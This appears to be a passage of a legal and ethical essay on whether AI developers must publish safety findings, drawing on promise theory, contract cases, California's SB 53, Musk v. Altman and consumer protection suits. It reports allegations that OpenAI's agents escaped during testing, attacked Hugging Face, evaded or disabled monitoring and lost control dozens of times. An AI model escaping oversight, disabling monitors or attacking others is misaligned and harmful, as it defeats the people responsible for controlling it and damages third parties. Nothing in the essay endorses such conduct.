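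A third possibility is that the AI developer accepts the promise on humanity's behalf. Albrecht suggests that a parent who promises her young child a good education can accept the promise for the child, because she is already responsible for the child. A developer could do the same for humanity only if it already had some responsibility for humanity. Defenders of the quasi-fiduciary argument try to establish that responsibility, so defenders of the promissory argument cannot assume it.

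### Vague promises and reserved discretion

A vague promise can be clearly broken, even if some cases are doubtful. OpenAI never stated how much safety research it would release, or how soon, but it does not follow, as critics conclude, that no refusal could count as a breach. A father who promises to visit his daughter often may or may not have kept his word if he comes four times a year, but he has broken it if he never comes. Similarly, a developer that promised to share safety research "regularly" would break the promise by sharing none.

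That reasoning applies only to extreme conduct, and OpenAI does publish safety research. If the promise concerned amounts, refusing to publish one paper would fall well within the vague region. But a promise can also limit the reasons on which someone acts. Raz argued that promises generally do this. On his view, a promise gives the promisor a reason to do what he said and a reason to disregard most ordinary considerations against it, such as inconvenience. He called the second kind of reason exclusionary.

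OpenAI said early on that it would not keep information private for private benefit. This statement leaves open how much the company will publish, but it excludes one reason for withholding a finding. Referees have similar discretion. Two good ones will often disagree about what counts as a foul, but neither may decide by asking which team paid him. A vague promise of this kind can therefore bar a company from suppressing a finding merely because it is embarrassing, even if nobody can say how many findings the company has to release.

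The word "merely" matters in practice because managers can usually cite a respectable reason as well. To find out which reason decided the matter, outsiders might ask whether the company published flattering papers with the same weakness in method, or whether managers raised the security worry before or after they saw the result. The difficulty of proving which reason was decisive makes breaches hard to detect, but it doesn't mean that they cannot occur.

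OpenAI can also point out that it reserved the right to publish less. Contract lawyers call "I'll pay you if I feel like it" an illusory promise, because it commits the speaker to nothing. OpenAI's reservation is narrower, since the Charter gives only safety and security concerns as reasons for publishing less. An employer who may cut bonuses "if profits fall" cannot cut them because he dislikes the staff, and a defender of the argument would read the Charter the same way.

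The comparison is flawed because the employer promised bonuses and then stated an exception, while OpenAI only forecast that it would publish less and why. A defender of the argument cannot treat this forecast as a complete list of exceptions and then dismiss it as a mere forecast when it goes against her. She does better to rely on the earlier statement about private benefit, which made an exception only for technologies that raised safety concerns and so ruled out an exception for embarrassment. The forecast does not grant the company that exception, but it does not rule it out either.

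### Changed circumstances

OpenAI made its most generous statements as a small nonprofit. It now sells products to a very large number of people, and its models in 2026 have abilities its founders could only guess at. Promises lapse when circumstances change enough. If a man promises to drive his friend to hospital and the hospital cancels the appointment, he no longer has to drive there. Rawls allowed for excusing conditions and Scanlon for special justifications, and these would surely cover withholding a finding that would help someone attack a power grid.

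A promise does not lapse merely because keeping it has become expensive. OpenAI now has customers and investors who might leave after bad news, so it has more to lose from candour than it did in 2015. But a promise not to keep secrets for private benefit is of little use until secrecy becomes profitable, so accepting profit as an excuse would cancel the promise in the very circumstances it was meant to cover.

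OpenAI has a stronger reply. It originally justified its openness by its nonprofit status, so it can argue that it promised openness only as a nonprofit. Similarly, a landlady who promises, as landlady, to mend the boiler does not have to mend it after she sells the house. But OpenAI itself chose to move its research into a company with shareholders. If the landlady sold the house to a company she controlled, the tenants would reasonably expect either her or the company to mend the boiler. OpenAI's business also kept the mission and agreed to publish the Charter as a description of its principles, so it can hardly disown everything the nonprofit said.

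OpenAI could still change its policy openly. People sometimes state a policy that they will follow until further notice, and they may withdraw it after fair warning. That seems the most natural reading of the 2015 announcement, since few laboratories would promise to run their research the same way for ever. If so, OpenAI was entitled to end the policy by telling its staff and the public. Quietly dropping it would break faith with anyone who had no way of knowing.

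### When a statement becomes a contract

Most promises have no legal force. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and only if the terms are definite enough for a judge to tell whether the promisor kept them. Work can count as something given in return, so an employer's written policies are among the institutional statements most likely to become contracts. Courts sometimes also enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel.

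The leading early case on employers' policies is *Toussaint v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980). When Charles Toussaint was hired, he asked about job security, was told he could stay as long as he did his job, and received a manual with a policy of releasing employees only for just cause. After the company dismissed him, Michigan's supreme court let him enforce the policy even though the parties had never negotiated over it. The judges reasoned that an employer who gains a more loyal and cooperative workforce by announcing such a policy may not then treat the promise as empty. This is close to Rawls's complaint about free-riding. The court also let employers avoid this result by making clear that they promised nothing, and many have since put disclaimers in their handbooks.

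California's supreme court was more cautious in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000). Bechtel, an engineering company, had eliminated John Guz's work unit after he had worked for the company for 22 years. Guz argued that his long service, his good reviews and the company's practices amounted to an unwritten agreement to dismiss him only for good cause. The court disagreed. One official had testified that Bechtel dismissed people only for good reason or lack of work, but the judges found this too brief and vague to take away the company's right to dismiss at will. They did accept that Bechtel's written personnel rules could contain enforceable terms, and sent the case back for a decision on whether Bechtel had followed its own layoff procedures.

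*Guz* matters more than *Toussaint* for OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies are headquartered in San Francisco. A researcher who sued there over a general statement about openness would be relying on the kind of evidence that failed in *Guz*. She would also have signed a confidentiality agreement. The court noted in *Guz* that an implied understanding generally cannot override an express term the employee has signed, and a judge would probably apply the same reasoning to an implied freedom to publish.

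The clearest example of a court enforcing a written promise of freedom to speak involves Marquette University, a private Jesuit institution. In November 2014, John McAdams, a tenured professor of political science there, criticised a graduate instructor by name on his personal blog. Marquette suspended him, and its president then made his return conditional on a letter accepting that the post was "reckless and incompatible with the mission and values of Marquette University". McAdams refused to write it and sued for breach of contract.

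In *McAdams v. Marquette University* (2018), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled for McAdams by four votes to two and ordered Marquette to reinstate him and pay the salary he had lost. The majority relied entirely on his contract, not on the US Constitution. This makes the case more useful for comparison, because the constitutional protection of free speech generally does not restrict private employers. McAdams's appointment letter made his employment subject to the university's rules for faculty and required him to follow policies in its handbook. The court treated those documents as part of the contract. One of the rules barred Marquette from disciplining staff in ways that would impair their academic freedom.

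The handbook also entitled teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of results", as long as they performed their other academic duties. The court did not have to apply this clause, because both sides agreed that McAdams had written the post as a citizen. Under the same clause, research for money should rest on an understanding with the university's authorities, a qualification that would matter in industry. So even at Marquette, a scientist doing commercial research would have had to check what she had agreed with her employer.

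Marquette argued that it had to balance academic freedom against other values at the core of its mission, such as care for every aspect of its members' lives. The majority called these values worthy aspirations but found them too uncertain to measure a professor's conduct against. It accepted that academic freedom is also hard to define precisely. But Marquette had taken its definition almost word for word from a 1940 statement by the American Association of University Professors, and the association's decades of explaining that statement gave the judges something definite to apply.

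By the ruling's reasoning, an AI company that gave its researchers a definite freedom to publish could not easily take it back by appealing to its mission, since Marquette tried that and lost. But a researcher who could rely only on the mission would probably lose too, because benefiting humanity is probably too uncertain a standard to bind a company if care for the whole person is too uncertain to bind a professor.

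The dissenting judges thought the majority had neglected the university's own academic freedom, including its freedom to decide who may teach. The majority replied that this freedom protects a university from the government but does not allow it to break its contracts. An AI developer might similarly claim a right to decide what research appears under its name, and it has that right unless it has agreed to limit it.

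OpenAI's Charter is weaker than Marquette's documents in two respects. Marquette's documents said who held the freedom and what it covered, while the Charter mentions neither researchers' publications nor any test for refusing one. Marquette also made its rules part of each professor's employment terms through the appointment letter. The Charter doesn't make itself part of an employment contract, so a researcher would have to find an offer letter or staff policy that adopted it. The 2015 announcement does name researchers, but it says only that they will be "strongly encouraged" to publish, not that they are entitled to.

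A definite commitment is not hard to write. A company could put this in its offer letters: "We will decide within 45 days whether we object to a paper on safety. We may object only to protect customers' data, trade secrets or public security, and will give our reasons in writing. If we do not object in time, you may publish." A judge could tell whether the company had met the deadline and given a permitted reason. The company would keep a substantial veto, but a researcher could still challenge a refusal made to avoid embarrassment.

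### Safety frameworks and California's SB 53

Legislators can also make a company's statements binding whether or not they were promises. SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large AI developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in one incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments under the framework and their results. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) explains. New York has adopted a similar duty to publish and follow a framework, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026).

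This answers several objections to the promissory argument. A framework takes effect without anyone having to accept it, and the Attorney General can enforce it for the public. A developer may change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may leave out information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but avoiding embarrassment is not a listed ground. It generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

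In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the complaint centres on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The framework set out risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. OpenAI promised to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each danger. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

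OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and said it shared its findings publicly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. It also said that its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. OpenAI had published assessments under the older policy. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

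That rating is unwelcome news about OpenAI's own product, so the company was not hiding everything inconvenient. The rating is a weaker answer on loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that danger. The card does include tests of the model's alignment, which bear on the same risk, but a reader cannot tell from them which tier OpenAI would assign. If OpenAI assigned tiers and left them out, it would need to explain why SB 53 did not require it to summarise them. If it assigned none, it would need to explain how it complied with its framework. The complaint is an allegation by an advocacy group, but anyone can check the omission by reading the system cards.

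Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them. A company therefore still benefits from writing vague rules. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an earlier Midas Project complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI responded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and critics disagreed. A developer that expects such disputes has an incentive to write "may" where it once wrote "will". The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is also modest for a company of OpenAI's size.

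California has another legal route that does not depend on a promise or a framework. The state sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws after experimental models attacked the website of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances about monitoring and secure testing while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts the allegations, OpenAI would be liable for breaching the duty not to mislead by creating a false impression of its safeguards. That would not establish that OpenAI had promised to publish its research on those safeguards.

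### The safeguard case

Whether the managers in the safeguard case break a promise by refusing the researcher's paper depends on what the company has said.

If the developer has said only that it will develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, it has stated an aim but given no assurance about research, so the argument from promising fails. Refusing to let researchers publish may still be wrong for other reasons, for example because it misleads customers about the filter.

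Suppose the company has also said, as OpenAI once did, that it will not keep information private for private benefit, and has never withdrawn the statement. The refusal then breaks its word, even if losing customers would set back the mission, because a company that has ruled out private benefit as a reason for secrecy cannot then use it as a reason by saying it serves the mission. The managers would have to show that publication would harm people outside the company, and they would have little evidence of that when the paper omits the wording needed to get past the filter.

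Even so, the company could keep its word by publishing the failure rate itself. The researcher would have a complaint of her own only if the company had also given its researchers an assurance. If it had announced that it encourages them to publish, she would have a moral complaint but probably no legal claim. If her contract contained a clause like the one with the 45-day deadline, she could sue, and the managers would have to defend their refusal on one of the permitted grounds.

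SB 53 might apply regardless of what the company had promised. If the filter guards against catastrophic misuse and the company tested it as part of an assessment under its published framework, the company would have to include the results in its summary when it released the model. It might not have to include a test done after the release, like hers, until it released a new or substantially modified model.

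## The argument from reliance

A café owner asks the baker next door what time he opens, and he says he expects to keep opening at five. He then watches her hire staff and print a breakfast menu that depends on his bread. He has promised nothing, but if he starts opening at eight without telling her, she has a fair complaint. He knew she was counting on him, and he could easily have warned her.

Defenders of the reliance argument think that AI developers are in the baker's position. Their argument runs:

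1. The company's statements led people to expect that it would be open about safety.
2. The company could foresee that they would act on this expectation.
3. They did act on it, and their trust was reasonable.
4. They will lose something if the company withholds its safety findings.
5. So the company must prevent the loss or make up for it.

The argument from reliance can use statements that don't count as promises, such as Anthropic's remark that it regularly shares what it learns about safety. But the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the promissory argument does, because a party can meet a duty based on reliance by giving enough notice before it stops. The baker, for example, can stop getting up at four if he gives the café owner a month's notice.

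### Expectations without promises

Besides his principle of fidelity, which covers promises, Scanlon proposed three principles for expectations that fall short of a promise. One of these, the principle of manipulation, forbids a person to get someone to do something by leading her to expect a return he does not intend to give, when he can foresee that she will lose by doing it. A laboratory would violate this principle if it recruited scientists with talk of open publishing while planning to stop it.

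The principle of due care requires people to take care not to give others reasonable but false expectations that are likely to cause them serious loss. A recruiter who told every candidate "we publish everything" without checking whether that was still true would violate this principle, even if he believed the claim.

The principle of loss prevention applies even to a laboratory that was sincere and later changed its mind. Anyone who has intentionally or negligently led others to expect something must take reasonable steps to protect them from significant loss, by doing what they expected, warning them in time, or compensating them. Scanlon thought that someone who makes a promise usually has to keep it and cannot give a warning instead.

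People also often rely on others without gaining any claim against them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his afternoon walk, but he would not have wronged them by staying at home, because he never invited them to depend on his routine. A company that describes its openness to attract staff and customers is more like the baker, because it wants people to act on what it tells them.

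### Promissory estoppel

American courts enforce some claims of this kind under promissory estoppel. Judges often follow the version in section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law from the American Law Institute. It has four elements:

- one party made a promise;
- that party should reasonably have expected the promise to lead the other party, or a third person, to act or to refrain from acting;
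- the promise did have that effect;
- a court can avoid injustice only by enforcing the promise.

Under Section 90, the remedy "may be limited as justice requires", so a court can award less than the full value of the promise.

The first element makes the legal doctrine much narrower than the moral argument. California courts also require the promise to be clear and unambiguous, which rules out descriptions, forecasts and most statements of aims. The baker's remark about his opening hours would fail this test.

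Some courts have been more generous. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a supermarket chain assured Joseph Hoffman, a Wisconsin baker, that $18,000 would be enough to get him a franchise. He sold his bakery and a small grocery shop to prepare, and the company then kept raising the figure. Wisconsin's supreme court let him recover losses even though the two sides had never agreed on franchise terms. But Hoffman relied on a specific figure and a series of personal instructions, and a reader of OpenAI's Charter has neither.

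### Recruits

Researchers have the best claim to have relied on statements about publishing. OpenAI told them in 2015 that it would strongly encourage them to publish, while competing for them with much richer companies. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founding researchers, told *Wired* in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two or three times what he thought he was worth. Others left university posts that are hard to get back.

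The early researchers' trust was reasonable because OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no products to protect. Someone who joins in 2026 is in a weaker position, because she can read in the Charter that OpenAI expects to publish less, and in the press that economists have left over the difficulty of publishing. To show that her trust was reasonable, she would need something more personal, such as a manager's assurance that the company does not block papers for being unflattering.

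Even then, the documents she signed would weaken her case. Besides its confidentiality terms, her contract probably contains an integration clause, under which the written document is the whole agreement and replaces any earlier promises. A court will not normally let her use a conversation with a recruiter to contradict such a document. Judges are also reluctant to apply promissory estoppel where the parties already have a contract on the same subject.

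These clauses don't protect a company that lied. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), Andrew Lazar left a family business in New York for a job in Los Angeles after the employer, Rykoff-Sexton, assured him that the job was secure and the company financially sound. He alleged that its managers knew both statements were false, and California's supreme court allowed him to sue for fraud. In *Riverisland Cold Storage v. Fresno-Madera Production Credit Association* (2013), the same court confirmed that people can use earlier conversations to prove fraud even when those conversations contradict a signed contract. California's Labor Code also forbids employers from knowingly misdescribing the kind of work a job involves to persuade someone to move for it, and lets the worker recover double damages.

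A researcher who sued for fraud would have to show that the company already intended to block unflattering papers when it recruited her. If it meant what it told her and changed its policy later, it did not defraud her, even if it treated her badly.

If she won, the court would most likely award her money. *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004) shows how a California court might calculate the amount. Toscano had resigned as general manager of a piano shop to take a job that a rival then failed to give him, and an appeal court let him claim the future wages he had lost by resigning. The same calculation could leave an AI researcher with nothing, because she probably earns far more than she did at her university. Her real loss is a record of published work and the chance to warn people about what she found, and neither has a market price. A judge would also be unlikely to order the company to approve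 her paper, because courts rarely force employers and employees to carry out the personal side of their agreements.

Morally, the company owes the researcher more than lost wages. If it tells her about a new publication policy before she starts a two-year study, she can choose another project or employer. If it tells her only when she submits the paper, letting her publish may be the only way to prevent the loss. The reliance argument therefore gives her a stronger claim to publish work she has already done than work she has not begun.

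### Donors and *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He complained, among other things, that it no longer described how it trained its models and how they worked, according to Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, an advocacy group's appeal to California's attorney general. He withdrew the suit in June and filed another in federal court that August.

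Musk and his AI company, xAI, eventually brought 26 claims against OpenAI and its executives. In its motion for summary judgment, a request to decide a case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) listed 13 claims that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed, including breach of an express contract and false advertising. Musk then dropped his claim that the founders had an unwritten contract. The main claims left were fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. Musk said he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

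The evidence on reliance came largely from a 2017 dispute over how to raise more money. The judge's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reproduced by FindLaw, describes the dispute. In September 2017, Musk told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with the nonprofit. Sam Altman, now the chief executive, replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Greg Brockman, now the president, sent a similar assurance. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they became a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose, three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

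If Brockman already meant to change the structure when he reassured Musk, he did something like what Scanlon's principle of manipulation forbids. But it is less clear that Musk believed the assurances. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that the others were swindling him, and he stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million that year.

OpenAI's main defence was that Musk's gifts were unrestricted. It argued that he had given money for its general purposes, which does not create a trust, and that its tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted gifts. It also pointed out that he had given the money through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that passes money to a new project, and through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose managers legally own the money once the donor has paid it in. OpenAI argued that by giving up control of the money, he had given up any right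 to sue over it.

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before trial and called the question of whether the gifts had created a trust a "toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, 2025). But she indicated that she would be inclined to stop the restructuring if they had, according to Fortune (2025).

She rejected OpenAI's motion in January 2026. She ruled that a donor could sue to enforce a charitable trust in California, even if he had paid through an intermediary. She also thought that a gift could have a specific purpose that matched the charity's ordinary work, as when someone gives a research hospital money for medical research. She left for trial the factual disputes over whether Musk had attached his two conditions and whether he had reasonably relied on the assurances of 2017.

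The trial did not settle the question of reliance. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that Musk dropped his fraud claims on April 25, 2026, days before it began. Those were the claims that required him to prove he had relied on what Altman and Brockman told him. He went to trial on breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

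After three weeks of evidence, a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously on May 18 that Musk had sued too late. The jurors took less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was complete, or at least that he knew of it, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had set up its for-profit business in 2019. The judge was free to reject the verdict but accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

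As a result, no court has decided whether OpenAI held Musk's gifts in trust or whether it broke such a trust. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was substantive rather than technical, because it meant Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. The verdict supports the claim that Musk held them back, but not the claim about why, because the jurors were not asked about his motives. Musk complained that the judge had licensed people to loot charities if they can "keep the looting quiet for a few years", according to *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026). This is also misleading, because the judge had treated the date on which Musk discovered the alleged wrong, or should have discovered it, as a central question. A charity that really kept its looting quiet would find it harder to win by arguing that the claims came too late.

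Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

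A victory for Musk might have done little to get safety findings published. His condition about open source, like the similar clause in OpenAI's 2015 certificate, did not cover safety findings. The remedies he sought would not have required anyone to publish a paper either. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

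A donor who cares about safety research can protect herself better by giving money for a named study on the written condition that the laboratory publishes the results within a year, whatever they are. The laboratory could not then plausibly say that the gift was unconditional.

### Customers and the public

Customers mostly rely on what a company says about safeguards rather than what it says about publishing. A hospital that buys access to a model may never have heard of the OpenAI Charter, but its managers will probably read that the model has filters against dangerous answers. They have little choice but to trust the company, because they cannot inspect its tests. Members of the public who never use the model depend on the same assurances, though it is harder to identify anything they did because of them.

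Consumer protection law largely avoids this difficulty, because a public official can usually act against statements that are likely to mislead people without having to find anyone who relied on them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this power when he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI, despite its assurances about monitoring and secure testing, missed or ignored signs over several weeks that its AI agents had escaped. According to Bonta, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

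Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation closest to the subject of safety findings, that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Whether that gap was deceptive depends on how OpenAI presented the 27. If it presented them as a complete list, or as typical when the others were worse, it misled its readers, but if it presented them as examples, it may have told the truth about them without disclosing the rest.

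OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Other laboratories' problems are a weak defence to a charge of misleading people, which depends on what OpenAI told those people. The reports are more relevant, but they came after the attack and so cannot show that the earlier assurances were accurate.

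Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. Other states have sued over ChatGPT itself. According to PPC Land (2026), the Florida Attorney General filed a case on June 1, 2026, accusing OpenAI of falsely assuring users that the product was safe. OpenAI disputes these allegations, as it does those in the California suit.

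The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, is making a similar inquiry. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

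The FTC can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It can also open and close an inquiry without accusing a company of wrongdoing. An inquiry could give officials access to unpublished safety findings, but the FTC generally keeps the documents it collects confidential, and the inquiry would not bring researchers any closer to publishing their work.

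### Liability for public statements: *Kasky v. Nike*

A company might object that a blog post about its safety practices is a contribution to public debate rather than advertising, and that the US Constitution protects such contributions. Nike made this argument in the 1990s, after critics accused it of tolerating abuse and illegally low pay in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike denied the accusations in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. Marc Kasky, a campaigner in San Francisco, sued, alleging that the denials were false.

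California's supreme court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). The majority held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, because Nike was promoting its sales by making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The judges did not decide whether the claims were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without a ruling, and Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories.

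By the same reasoning, an AI developer in California can be liable for a false statement about its testing or monitoring even if the statement appears in an essay rather than an advertisement. Private plaintiffs would find it harder to use the ruling today. Kasky did not claim to have bought shoes because of Nike's letters, but since 2004, when California's voters changed the law, a private plaintiff has had to show that she lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A business that paid for a model because of its advertised filter might be able to show this, but a worried citizen could not. The attorney general doesn't have to show any such loss.

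The case also discouraged openness. After the 2002 ruling, Nike announced that it would not release that year's corporate responsibility report, because anything in it might lead to another lawsuit. A company that fears liability for what it publishes can either make its statements more accurate or make fewer of them. AI developers have a similar incentive. Boone notes that Bonta supported his case against OpenAI by citing the company's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models were harder to supervise. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that such findings are dangerous to publish.

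Bonta can reply that he is suing over the gap between what OpenAI knew and what it told people, and that a company that publishes its failures promptly leaves no such gap. This is a good reason for a company to publish before it makes reassuring claims. The argument is less persuasive to a company that has already made such claims, because each new finding may show that one of them was false.

### Investors and the aspirational defence

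Investors read the companies' statements more closely than most people and have stronger legal rights if those statements are false. When a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, federal law presumes in many fraud cases that investors relied on its statements, on the theory that the share price reflects what the company has told the market.

The usual defence is that a statement was aspirational, meaning it expressed an ideal rather than a fact. Hewlett-Packard (HP) used this defence successfully after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010. An internal investigation had found that he broke the company's code of conduct, in part through inaccurate expense reports connected with a contractor. HP had promoted the code heavily after an earlier scandal, and Hurd had endorsed it. HP's share price fell after he left, and a pension fund sued, arguing that the code had misled investors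 about how its leaders behaved.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). The judges reasoned that a code of ethics describes the conduct a company wants and does not imply that everyone always complies. If it did, any serious breach could become securities fraud. They also noted that federal rules require listed companies to disclose whether they have such a code, so investors could hardly treat its existence as a guarantee.

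The defence would probably cover most of the mission language. "Developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity" is at least as aspirational as HP's code, and so is OpenAI's commitment to the broad adoption of safety research. "Our test environment is cut off from the internet" is different because an engineer can check it. "We have robust monitoring" falls in between. A court might dismiss it as praise, or might find it misleading if the company knew its monitors had missed escapes for weeks. In the safeguard case, the company could hardly call its listing of the filter an aspiration, because the listing described a protection already in place.

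In 2018, Google's staff found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. A memo warned executives that disclosure would attract regulators, and the company kept the flaw secret. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over that statement, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The ruling matters for any AI developer that tells investors its safeguards "could" fail when its researchers have already found that they do.

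Yet the investors complained about a misleading statement, not about secrecy itself. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a company can violate the main federal rule against securities fraud by telling a half-truth, but not by pure silence. The rules for registration statements, like the one Anthropic filed in 2026, go further and penalise companies for omitting facts that regulations require. But those regulations serve investors, and a finding that a filter is weak might matter greatly to other developers while hardly affecting the share price.

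Investors also have conflicting interests in publication. Someone about to buy shares wants to know about a failed safeguard, but someone about to sell would rather it stayed secret until the sale. OpenAI warned early investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". An investor who accepted this warning can't reasonably object if the company publishes something that reduces its profits. But she has no special claim to demand publication either, because the warning was about her chances of making money.

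### Why these laws seldom compel publication

A company can usually stop misleading people by saying less. The managers in the safeguard case could do so by deleting one line from their safety report, without publishing the finding.

California's courts have been cautious about requiring businesses to volunteer information. Robert Hodsdon sued the chocolate maker Mars for not disclosing on its labels that some of its cocoa might come from farms using child or slave labour. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), the Ninth Circuit accepted that consumers might care about this but found that Mars had no duty to put it on the label. Earlier cases had required sellers to disclose defects that made a product unsafe, and some had extended this to defects that stopped it from working. A failing filter might count as either kind of defect, but a warning to buyers would satisfy the duty.

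Judges and regulators sometimes compel a company to speak. For decades, the makers of Listerine advertised the mouthwash as a protection against colds. The FTC found the claim false, and in 1977 a federal appeal court upheld its order that future advertisements state that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats. A court could similarly order an AI developer to admit that a filter it had praised often fails. But because such an order is meant to correct a particular false belief, it would require only a statement about the filter, not publication of the researcher's paper.

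Legislators who want more than this generally have to pass a law that names what companies must publish, as California did with SB 53. Another California law requires developers to disclose what data they used to train their models. xAI challenged that law, but a district court declined to suspend it, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Such laws apply to developers whether or not they have a public-benefit mission and whether or not anyone relied on their statements.

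Under the moral argument from reliance, developers owe somewhat more than the law requires, because they must give timely notice of any retreat from openness. OpenAI could meet this duty by announcing that it will no longer publish research that damages its business. The announcement would be honest and would give future recruits and donors fair warning, though OpenAI would lose some of them. Other developers and members of the public would gain less, because they would know that OpenAI was withholding findings but not what the findings were.

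## What nonprofit control and benefit corporation law require of directors

Contract, fraud and consumer protection law apply to any company's statements. But OpenAI and Anthropic have written their missions into the documents that govern their directors, so a director might break the law by ignoring the mission even if nobody relied on it. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute covers the directors of both companies. Charity law covers the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, and it gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware the leverage to set conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

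### Delaware's benefit corporation statute

Sections 362 and 365 of Delaware's public benefit corporation statute require directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. Neither section ranks the three or gives a method for weighing them.

A board could therefore decide the safeguard case either way. Directors have to consider stockholders' financial interests along with other things, so they could take into account the customers the company might lose if the researcher published. But they would break the rule if they considered only that loss.

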